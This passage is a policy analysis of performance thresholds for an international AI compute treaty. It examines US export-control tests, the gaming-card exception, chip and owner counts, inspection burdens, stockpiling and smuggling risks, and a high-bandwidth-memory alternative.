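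If one developer had all the smuggled chips in one place, they could complete 5.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than the largest known training run used (own calculation). The reporting suggests buyers hold them in much smaller lots. Sellers told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one seller described an order of 2,000. If they were H100s, 2,000 chips could complete 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, slightly less than GPT-4's training took. Even 200 could complete 1.7 × 10^24, which is over the limit in the MIRI draft (own calculations). Scattered ownership therefore gives some protection against a hidden run at the frontier, but almost none against a run of 10^24 operations.

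## The performance line used in US export controls

US export controls set their main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, slightly below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100. A treaty that used the US rule as its threshold would cover about 29 million of the world's 31 million accelerators and 99% of their computing capacity (own estimates). The US rule is stricter for chips sold for data centers than for other chips. A treaty that applied the 4,800 limit to every chip would also cover about 2.5 million gaming and workstation cards. That would increase the number of owners covered by a factor of 50 to 200 and the computing capacity covered by about 2%.

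### How the rule classifies a chip

The current tests date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They use TPP together with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimeters, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. The table follows the wording in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

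| How the company sells the chip | TPP and performance density | What an exporter to China must do |
|---|---|---|
| For data centers | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Get a license |
| For data centers | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which can demand a license |
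| For other uses | TPP of 4,800 or more | Notify BIS, which can demand a license |
| For other uses | TPP below 4,800 | Nothing under this rule |

The density test stops designers from avoiding the limit by dividing a chip into smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 9,600 and an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 12. Four chips a quarter of the size would each have a TPP of 2,400, but their density would still be 12, so the rule would still cover them. To get below the density limit, a designer has to make a chip that is slow for its size, which wastes expensive silicon.

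Nvidia did this with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2 (own calculation from a silicon area of 814 square millimeters). The H20 therefore falls outside both data-center tiers, and the US government had to restrict it separately in 2025.

The third row of the table is the consumer exception. To use it for China, an exporter must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days in advance, according to BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. The notice must include the chip's TPP and density and a data sheet showing how the company designed and marketed the chip. If BIS does not object within 25 days, the exporter can ship.

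Marketing matters because cards sold for different uses can contain the same chip. Nvidia uses one design in the RTX 4090, the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card and the L40S server card. All three have a TPP between 5,200 and 5,900, but the L40S needs a license for China, while the RTX 4090 can qualify for the exception.

BIS has since added a check that does not depend on how a chip is marketed. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is for data centers and over the limit. An approved designer can overcome this presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and density. A factory or approved packaging company can overcome it by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A treaty could use a similar presumption to register chips before companies decide how to market them.

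### Who needs a license in late 2026

Since 2023, BIS has left the limit unchanged and has mostly changed who may buy chips above it. Exporters need a license to send these chips to China and many other countries, or to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. BIS confirmed in 2026 that the worldwide requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

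In January 2026, BIS relaxed its export policy for China. It now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The policy limits China's purchases of each model to half of US sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that this would allow China to buy up to 850,000 H200s.

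The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened other rules on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company that meets the rule's conditions. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing that it had never enforced.

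The November rule also limits remote access. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips. By the report's yardstick, a customer with that capacity could complete a run of 6.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, more than DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash but less than it used for V4-Pro (own calculations). Linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among them.

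The consumer exception probably remains in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 740* still included it in August 2026, and none of the changes in Morrison Foerster's summary removes it.

These rules all govern sales and transfers, mostly across borders. An American company can buy a million covered chips for use in the United States without reporting them to BIS. A treaty could use the same performance tests, but it would have to create its own obligations for chip owners.

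### The count with the consumer exception

The first count is for a treaty that covers both data-center tiers and fully exempts gaming and workstation cards. Such a treaty would be simpler than US law, which still requires exporters to give notice before sending the fastest of these cards to China.

| Accelerators | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 26 | 41 |
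| TPP below 4,800, but high enough density | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| **Total above the line (own estimate)** | **about 29 (25–33)** | **about 42 (35–50)** |
| Below the line: Nvidia H20 and V100 | about 2 | under 0.3 |

The density tests bring in Google's TPU v5e and v4, Amazon's first Trainium chips and Cambricon's Siyuan 590. Most of these chips are clearly covered even without an exact figure for their silicon area. Chipmaking machines can print at most about 858 square millimeters at once, so a chip made from one piece of silicon with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of at least 2.8 (own calculation) and must fall into one of the two tiers. By the same reasoning, the Siyuan 590 and the slower versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B are covered even though their published speeds fall on both sides of 4,800.

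The US rule would cover about 80% of the capacity that Chinese companies have acquired officially, including every Ascend chip in the inventory, while a line set at one H100 would cover about 10% (own calculation). The rest is nearly all H20s, which could complete 19 runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days if one developer had them all (own calculation). A treaty could cover the H20s by lowering the rule's 2,400 limit by 2%.

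Extending coverage from the one-H100 line to this one adds 12 million chips but relatively few owners, because Google and Amazon hold most of their own older chips and would already be declaring newer ones. The new small owners would mainly have A100s or Chinese chips, which total 3.1 million. If a tenth of these are in holdings of 16 to 64 chips, they have roughly 5,000 to 19,000 owners. Adding these owners to the estimate for the one-H100 line gives 10,000 to 40,000 small owners, with some counted twice because they have both old and new chips (own estimates).

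To detect the loss of enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would need to make about 10,700 checks per 100-day round, or 39,000 a year. That is about 6,000 more a year than at the one-H100 line, enough work for six more inspectors. Most of the checks would be at large data centers, so a round would take about 500 to 1,300 visits (own estimates).

### The cards just above and below 4,800

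Only four non-data-center cards in the inventory exceed the limit: the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090, and the RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. The RTX 4090 exceeds it by only 10%.

Nvidia responded to the limit by making a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090D. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reported that the card's TPP was below the 4,800 limit. Nvidia's advertised speed for the card implies a TPP of 4,708, which is about 11% below the RTX 4090's and 2% below the limit (own calculations).

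The RTX 4090D can be exported without a license partly because the rule treats consumer chips separately. Its density is about 7.7, above the strict limit of 5.92 (own calculation, from a silicon area of about 609 square millimeters). If Nvidia sold the same card for data centers, it would need a license.

Nvidia's RTX 5090D came even closer to the limit, with a TPP of 4,750 according to *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. Nvidia reduced the card's AI speed by 29% but left its other specifications almost the same as the RTX 5090's. It may also have restricted how owners can combine the cards. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relayed a forum user's report that the card locks itself during certain workloads and in computers with several GPUs. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one user and the card had not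 yet gone on sale. Still, a limit on combining cards would suit a treaty well, because training a large model requires many linked cards.

The US government apparently decided that a low TPP was not enough to exempt a chip from restrictions. In 2025 it extended them to the RTX 5090D, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China*, and Nvidia was reportedly preparing a replacement with 25% less memory bandwidth. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model* (2025) reported that the replacement would have 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 but the same number of processing cores.

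A treaty with a 4,800 limit would exempt both the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5090D, although each contains nearly the same hardware as a covered card. If software slows these cards, an owner who removed that restriction would have a card fast enough to be covered but with an exempt card's serial number. The treaty body would need to know how the manufacturer had slowed each model and whether anyone could undo it.

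### The count without the exception

The second count applies the 4,800 limit to every chip but keeps the density tests for data-center chips only. Applying the density tests to gaming cards would cover many mass-market models. The second count adds about 1.5 million RTX 4090s, 0.7 million RTX 5090s and 0.2 to 0.5 million top workstation cards. Those numbers come mainly from Valve's survey of Steam users and Nvidia's revenue, so the total could be from 1.4 to 4.5 million.

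| | With the exception | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 29 million | 29 million |
| Gaming and workstation cards | None | 2.5 million (1.4–4.5 million) |
| H100-equivalents covered | 41.7 million | 42.7 million |
| Owners | 10,000–40,000 | about 2 million (1.3–3.5 million) |
| Checks per 100-day round | 10,700 | 10,950 |
| Visits per round | 500–1,300 | 750–1,550 |

(All figures are own estimates. The checks use the same significant quantity as before, enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations.)

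The number of visits increases much less than the number of owners because the cards hold so little of the total capacity. Inspectors would make about 250 extra checks per round, nearly all in separate homes and offices. At nearly $700 each, the earlier estimate for home visits, these checks would cost about $640,000 a year (own calculation).

Keeping the register accurate would be harder. At ten minutes per card, owners would spend about 425,000 hours on their first declarations, a year's work for 250 people. If a tenth of the cards were sold each year, the treaty body would have to record 250,000 sales annually, many between private individuals (own estimates). Under the MIRI draft's rules for covered chips, each seller would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

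Register errors, already a problem for accelerators, would make diversion hard to detect through random checks. If 5% of entries were out of date, a round of 250 checks would find about 13 cards missing for innocent reasons, and a real diversion would add only about three (own calculations).

In return, the treaty would cover about 1 million more H100-equivalents (0.5–1.7 million). Moving from the one-H100 line to the US rule for accelerators would add far more, 7 million worldwide, and bring in far fewer new owners.

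Even so, at the yardstick's 50% utilization, about 350 RTX 4090s or 280 RTX 5090s could complete 10^24 operations in 100 days (own calculations). Nvidia's limit on high-precision addition could double the number of cards needed, and slow connections between cards would raise it further. But 700 RTX 4090s would still fit in one room, and the exception would leave them outside the treaty because Nvidia sold them for gaming. A run of 10^26 operations would need at least 35,000 RTX 4090s, which would be much harder to buy and connect unnoticed.

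### Server processors that reach the limit

A treaty that copied the US rule could also cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every server. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) checked more than 900 AI chip products against the US controls and found 13 Intel Xeon CPUs that appeared to fall into the tier requiring notice to BIS. Three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full license.

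BIS probably didn't intend its performance limits to cover CPUs. Its list of covered chip types includes GPUs, TPUs and several others but not CPUs, even though BIS named CPUs in a separate, weaker control. But the list is not exclusive, so CSET concludes that any CPU above the limits needs a license.

CPUs are reaching the limits because designers have added units that multiply and add matrices, the main arithmetic in AI. This avoids the delay of moving data to a separate accelerator. Manufacturers rarely publish the resulting speed, so CSET calculates it as follows:

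trillions of operations per second = operations per core per cycle × cores × billions of cycles per second / 1,000

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Intel's 64-core Xeon Platinum 8592+ can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle. With all cores boosted, it runs at 2.9 billion cycles a second and has a TPP of about 3,040, which puts it in the tier that requires notice. At its base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second, its TPP is about 1,990 and it is in neither tier (own calculations from Intel's specifications). CSET used the boosted speed where it could, but notes that BIS has not said which speed to use.

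CSET expected more CPUs to exceed the limits over time. By the same method, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P has a TPP of about 6,700, which exceeds even the main limit (own calculation). Designers could respond by disabling the matrix units in some models, as CSET expects them to do for China.

The counts above exclude CPUs. Many of the fastest CPUs are probably in AI servers, where one CPU often coordinates four or more accelerators. Covering those would add entries to the register but few new sites. Covering CPUs in ordinary business servers would be more of a burden, because it could extend the treaty to owners with no interest in AI. To CSET's knowledge, companies use CPUs mainly to run trained models, not to train them. A treaty on training could reasonably exempt CPUs for now, as long as it stated the exemption explicitly and reviewed it when faster CPUs appeared.

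### Could someone stockpile gaming cards?

Erich Grunewald studied this possibility in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* simulated three ways that Chinese buyers might acquire as many high-end gaming cards as possible by 2035:

- **Baseline:** buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls.
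- **Massive investment:** buyers spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market. Grunewald considered this implausible, because BIS would probably respond, and used it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** buyers have less access to legal imports and turn partly to smuggling.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number by roughly two-thirds. Such a stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, and within five years it could support a training run as large as Grunewald expected for GPT-5, but it would not keep pace with the frontier.

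Grunewald estimated that accelerators would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Gaming cards were still attractive because they cost less than a tenth as much and offered three to six times more theoretical speed per dollar. News reports suggested that Chinese workshops were already refitting cards with more memory or a different shape for use in data centers. Nvidia's software license prohibits using its gaming cards this way, but Grunewald thought a determined engineering team could manage the practical difficulties.

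The speed gap has widened faster than Grunewald forecast, at least on paper. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, but a Blackwell accelerator has about six times the TPP of an RTX 5090 (own calculations). These ratios compare peak speeds, so they are not directly comparable with Grunewald's estimates for actual training.

Chinese buyers also got American chips through smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Together they have the computing power of about 2 million RTX 4090s (own calculation), which is more than the central estimate of the number of RTX 4090s in the world. So far, smuggled accelerators have almost certainly been a bigger problem for US controls than gaming cards.

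Grunewald argued that the incentive to stockpile would depend largely on whether China could make enough AI chips of its own. CNAS estimates that China's production in 2026 will equal about 390,000 H200s, or 1.2 million RTX 4090s (own calculation). This figure is the average of two widely differing forecasts, so actual output could be much higher or lower. Licensed H200s could further reduce demand for gaming cards, but Chinese customs officials have reportedly told agents that the chips may not enter the country. The new limits on remote access tend to increase demand for gaming cards, because they close off an alternative to owning chips.

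A stockpile of chips can become more dangerous as training methods improve, even if it falls further behind the frontier every year. Training GPT-4 would take about 7,400 RTX 4090s running for 100 days, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a far more capable model, would take about 3,400 (own calculations).

### Whether a treaty should keep the exception

Aaron Scher of MIRI, who led the writing of its draft treaty, expects a treaty to classify the most powerful desktop cards sold for AI as AI chips and control them. He is more concerned about covering ordinary computers. He thinks restricting the top gaming cards would be tolerable, but restricting consumer laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. He holds these views tentatively, and the MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a technical body.

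Cards like the RTX PRO 6000 could justify Scher's approach. The RTX PRO 6000 has half the TPP of an H100 but more memory (96 gigabytes against 80), and about 230 of them could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days (own calculation). Being used in a desktop computer seems a weak reason to exempt such a card from a treaty.

Grunewald advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips "for the time being". He wanted BIS to replace it eventually, but he knew of no technical definition that would separate the two groups precisely enough to keep designers from working around it. The RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D support his concern about workarounds. He also recommended that BIS monitor where gaming cards went, require more checks from sellers, and refuse the exception for blacklisted buyers and for any future card well suited to large AI workloads.

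Grunewald was writing about exports, where regulators can block the next sale of a wrongly exempted card. A treaty has to deal with cards that people already own, which makes a broad rule more expensive but also makes an exemption harder to reverse. The best choice depends on the smallest run the treaty needs to prevent. The exemption leaves out little that a violator could realistically use for runs of 10^26 operations, but a buyer could exploit it for runs of 10^24 with less than $600,000 of RTX 5090s at launch price (own calculation).

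A treaty could cover the top workstation cards and leave the gaming cards off the register. That would add only 200,000 to 500,000 cards, mostly owned by businesses. For the RTX 4090 and 5090, it could put the duty on sellers, as the US exception does, by requiring them to report any customer who buys more than a few dozen. This would spare nearly all gamers and make it harder to assemble hundreds of new cards unnoticed. It would do much less about used cards, which a patient buyer could collect from many private owners.

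## A lower line that reaches older accelerators and ordinary gaming cards

The US rule leaves out two notable accelerators, Nvidia's H20 and V100. A treaty could include them by covering every chip with a TPP of 2,000 or more, but that threshold would also cover about 20 million gaming and workstation cards, roughly ten for each accelerator added (own estimate). A rule based on high-bandwidth memory instead of speed would cover nearly all the same accelerators and almost no gaming cards.

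### Why slow accelerators still matter

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but Nvidia gave it more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and higher memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35). When a trained language model writes text, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cited an estimate that the H20 was about 20% faster than the H100 at this work. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 19% higher (own calculation).

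A treaty on training has reason to cover chips that are mainly good at running models, such as the H20, because developers now run models as part of training them. IFP cites the generation of synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. H20s could run the models while faster chips did the rest of the training.

There is also some evidence that the Chinese company Tencent trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. Tencent's published code mentions H20s, although the instructions cover only fine-tuning. Training reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations. US rules forbid exporting chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain speed, equal to about 2,700 H20s in one place. IFP calculates that training the model on fewer than that would have taken four to nine months, and infers that Tencent probably used more. That range assumes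 16-bit arithmetic, which weakens the inference. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, 2,700 H20s would need about 100 days (own calculation).

For a treaty, the small number of chips needed matters more. About 780 H20s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days (own calculation), and the inventory contains 1.5 million of them. It could have contained many more, because Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million by April 2025, when the US government intervened. Epoch AI records $4.6 billion of H20 sales that spring at $10,000 to $13,000 each, or 350,000 to 460,000 chips (own calculation). By October 2025 the government had approved only limited quantities for export, according to IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025).

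The V100 is much older, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. About 1,850 of them could complete 10^24 operations in 100 days using 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation). Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, contained 27,648 V100s, enough for 15 such runs. The laboratory retired Summit in November 2024, but the MIRI draft's rule for decommissioned chips would still require the United States to account for each of its V100s.

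### Gaming cards near the 2,000 line

The table compares the two accelerators with gaming cards of similar speed. The TPP figures are this report's calculations from the manufacturers' specifications, without the doubling for skipped zeros.

| Chip | Memory | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 3,602 |
| Nvidia RTX 4080 Super | 16 GB | 3,344 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | 3,114 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 2,812 |
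| **Nvidia H20** | 96 GB | 2,368 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 2,272 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 Super | 12 GB | 2,272 |
| **Nvidia V100, server-board version** | 16 or 32 GB | 2,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 1,976 |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX | 24 GB | 1,965 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 1,904 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 | 12 GB | 1,864 |
| **Nvidia V100, plug-in version** | 16 or 32 GB | 1,792 |
| Nvidia RTX 4060 | 8 GB | 968 |

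The RTX 4070 Super, a fairly ordinary gaming card, has nearly as much TPP as an H20. A rule based only on arithmetic performance therefore cannot separate them, even though the H20 has eight times as much memory and about eight times the bandwidth.

Small changes to the line also determine whether millions of gaming cards are covered. A line at 2,000 excludes the plug-in V100. Lowering it by a tenth to include that card would also cover the RTX 5070, 4070 and 3080 and the RX 7900 XTX, adding perhaps 9 to 17 million gaming cards. Raising it to 2,300 would still cover the H20, but it would exclude every V100 and exempt 4 to 6 million owners of cards like the RTX 4070 Super and RTX 3090 (own estimates).

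These counts come from Valve's Steam survey, like the earlier ones for the RTX 4090 and 5090. They assume that 9 to 14% of active Steam computers have a desktop card with a TPP of 2,000 or more, and that another 0.5 to 1.2% are laptops with a chip that fast. These shares are rough readings of the 2025 surveys, with an allowance for later sales. The estimate for workstation cards again comes from Nvidia's revenue.

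| Chips with a TPP of 2,000 or more | Units (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that the US rule already covers | 29 | 41.7 |
| H20 and V100 | about 2 | under 0.3 |
| Desktop gaming cards | 18 (12–27) | 3.6 (2.3–5.5) |
| Laptop chips | 1.3 (0.7–2.3) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) |
| Workstation cards | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) |
| **Total (own estimate)** | **about 51** | **about 46** |

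The cards would make up 40% of the register and 9% of its computing capacity. Owners would spend about 3.4 million hours declaring them at ten minutes per card, a year's work for 2,000 people. If a tenth of the cards changed hands each year, the treaty body would also have to process 2 million transfers a year (own estimates).

### Every discrete graphics card

A treaty that covered every graphics card would need no performance line. Suppliers shipped about 46.6 million desktop graphics cards in the year to September 2026 (own calculation). That total adds Peddie's figures for 2026 to the 11.5 million cards that GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report* gives for the last quarter of 2025.

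Laptop sales are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that about 20 million separate GPUs were sold for desktops and laptops in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting Peddie's 12.5 million desktop boards leaves 7.5 million for laptops, slightly above the top of the range calculated earlier for the third quarter. Combined annual sales are therefore between 60 and 77 million, or 160,000 to 210,000 new register entries a day (own estimates).

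The number in use is harder to estimate. In December 2025, Peddie (2025) forecast an installed base of 152 million desktop boards in 2029. The forecast in the next quarterly report was 172 million in 2028, and by mid-2026 it was 193 million in 2030. A forecast that changes this much in under a year is weak evidence, but even the lowest figure, plus the low estimate of 70 million laptop chips, would mean a register of more than 220 million entries (own calculation). The estimate used here remains 240 to 345 million.

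Under the sampling rule, the number of home visits depends mostly on how small a training run the treaty needs to prevent.

| | Cards with a TPP of 2,000 or more | Every discrete card |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 20 million (13–31 million) | 240–345 million |
| H100-equivalents | 4.1 million (2.6–6.3 million) | 8–24 million |
| Visits per 100-day round to detect a loss large enough for 10^26 operations | 1,050 (670–1,600) | 2,100–6,200 |
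| Visits per round for 10^24 operations | 105,000 (67,000–162,000) | 205,000–615,000 |
| Inspectors needed for 10^24 operations | 890 (570–1,370) | 1,700–5,200 |

(All figures are own estimates. They assume one card per visit and two visits per inspector per working day.)

A few dozen inspectors could make all the visits for the larger run, but the smaller one would require 6 to 19 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has, working almost entirely in private homes. Register errors would probably defeat even the smaller inspection program. If 5% of entries were out of date, innocent absences would outnumber those caused by diversion by at least 35 to one (own calculation).

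### Registration at sale and bulk purchases

A lighter rule would apply to shops instead of households. Shops would record the serial number of each card they sold and the buyer's name, and nobody would have to declare cards they already owned.

Registering cards at sale would leave the register mostly empty at first. A year's sales equal only about a quarter of the cards in use, and because cards typically last 4.7 years, replacing the rest would take most of a treaty's first five years. By then, if a tenth of cards changed hands privately each year, about a fifth of entries would name the wrong owner (own calculation). Registration at sale is therefore a poor basis for random inspections, but it can show when one buyer is accumulating cards. For that purpose, the register doesn't need to include people who buy only one.

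The MIRI draft comes close to this approach, since it requires monitoring of chip sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered mandatory registration of all such sales but left it out because they expected few chips of that class to remain outside the clusters that countries had listed. If the limit refers to the size of a purchase, three RTX 4090s would just exceed it (own calculation). Shops would then report some enthusiasts and small studios but very few ordinary gamers.

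In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think a treaty could probably exempt consumer cards, provided governments stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They expect intelligence agencies and data-center inspections to expose a government or large company that used gaming cards in large numbers. If that weren't enough, a treaty body could ask distributors to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

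The sampling rule gives a rough size for that sample. An average desktop card has a TPP of 500 to 1,200, so a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take 154,000 to 370,000 cards, or 1.4 to 3.3% of the boards shipped in the third quarter of 2026. If a violator bought them all in one quarter, auditors would need to trace only about 90 to 220 cards to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the violator's. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time would take only 1,540 to 3,700 cards, and auditors would have to trace 9,000 to 22,000 for the same chance of finding one (own calculations).

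That is a manageable amount of paperwork, but it works only if auditors can recognize a false customer. If shops reported anyone who bought more than 20 cards, a violator could still obtain 350 RTX 4090s by hiring 18 buyers. Collecting enough average cards for 10^26 operations would take at least 7,700 buyers (own calculations). Someone among thousands of buyers would probably talk, but 18 people might not. Shop reports would also miss sales of used cards. Monitoring bulk purchases would therefore be enough against very large runs, but only a partial defense against runs of 10^24 operations.

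Aarne and Petrie also suggest making new cards less useful for clusters, for example with a small tax on fast networking features or on hardware that can run any software. Games consoles already restrict what their owners can run. A tax would not affect the hundreds of millions of cards already sold, and they think recalling those would be impractical. They conclude that limits on consumer sales would probably not be worthwhile.

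### The privacy objection and the case for covering home computers

Privacy is the main objection to covering gaming cards, and even Scher and colleagues, who favor very strict controls on AI, raise it on moral grounds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, adds that minimally invasive monitoring is more politically feasible because people worry about privacy and authoritarian rule.

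Leaving gaming cards out of the treaty to protect privacy would be risky if the cards can do the prohibited work. Together they hold 8 to 24 million H100-equivalents, nominally enough for 680 to 2,050 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days (own calculation). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a treaty that aims to control tens of AI chips must also ensure that nobody secretly assembles 100 gaming cards.

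This reply gets stronger over time if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, because work that takes 350 RTX 4090s today would take about 39 in two years and a single card in a little over five years (own calculation). The MIRI draft's limits on AI research are meant to stop this trend. Anyone who rejects both those limits and home monitoring needs another way to deal with it.

Cards gathered in one building, however, pose different problems from cards networked across people's homes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that effective pooling of gaming GPUs would cause "major problems for a verification regime" and that preventing it could harm privacy. They cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent. Mining shows that people will gather large numbers of gaming cards when it is profitable, but it gives little evidence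 about whether such cards could train AI models together, because mining cards hardly need to communicate with one another.

Cards that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Sending that much data takes about 6 seconds over a 25-gigabit link, the speed the MIRI draft uses to separate data-center connections from ordinary ones, and 53 minutes over a home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second (own calculations). Most gaming cards also have only 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, so one card could not hold the model.

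Developers have nonetheless trained models over the internet. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. It trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. In 2026 a group of separate participants released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that they had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 and almost half of the MIRI draft's limit, but still only about 1/2,000 of a frontier run of 10^27 (own calculations).

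Both projects used data-center accelerators, many of them grouped in servers with fast internal connections, so they are only indirect evidence about gaming cards. They do suggest that Aarne and Petrie are right to think frontier training across home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible", but assuming the same for runs of 10^24 operations would be unwise.

If linked home cards achieved only 10% of their peak speed, a fifth of the rate assumed for a data center, a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days would need 7,700 to 18,500 average cards. A run of 10^26 would need 100 times as many, or 770,000 to 1.85 million (own estimates). In 2020, volunteers had hundreds of thousands of graphics cards working at once for Folding@home, which uses idle home computers for medical research, but its calculations split into independent pieces far more easily than training does.

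But a project that recruits thousands of strangers is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice large pools of consumer hardware, and an investigator could join one. Treaty enforcers could then act against the organizers without registering anyone's card. Several hundred fast cards in one private building are much easier to conceal and much better for training, and inspectors visiting ordinary homes would almost never find them.

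### High-bandwidth memory as a second test

IFP suggested another way to cover the H20, by restricting data-center chips that contain high-bandwidth memory. This memory sits beside the processor inside the same package, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. An owner cannot easily add or remove it, so a chip's model number normally shows whether the chip has it.

Every H20 and V100 has high-bandwidth memory, including the plug-in V100s that fall below 2,000 TPP. Nearly all the other accelerators in the inventory have it too, apart from some of Amazon's older Inferentia chips. Current gaming cards from Nvidia, AMD and Intel use GDDR instead.

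| Chip | TPP | Line at 2,000 | High-bandwidth memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia V100, plug-in version | 1,792 | Missed | Covered |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | Covered | Spared |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 Super (gaming) | 2,272 | Covered | Spared |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (workstation and server) | 8,000 | Covered | Missed |
| Nvidia L40S (server) | 5,864 | Covered | Missed |
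| Nvidia A10 (server) | 2,000 | Covered | Missed |
| AMD Radeon VII (gaming, 2019) | about 430 | Spared | Covered |

As the last row shows, some older gaming cards used high-bandwidth memory. AMD sold several between 2015 and 2019. All are very slow by current standards, so a minimum TPP of 1,000 would exempt them. That minimum would still cover Nvidia's Titan V, an expensive enthusiast card from 2017 with a TPP of about 1,760, and might cover Intel's Xeon Max, a server CPU with the same kind of memory (own calculations).

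The server cards are a more serious omission. The inventory leaves out Nvidia's L40, for which Epoch AI cites an analyst's forecast of $2 to $3 billion in 2023 sales. At an assumed $7,500 each, that is 270,000 to 400,000 cards, with the capacity of perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 H100s (own estimate). Chip designers could also leave out high-bandwidth memory on purpose. In 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a data-center chip that uses GDDR memory instead, and Cerebras builds very large AI chips that keep their working data on the processor itself.

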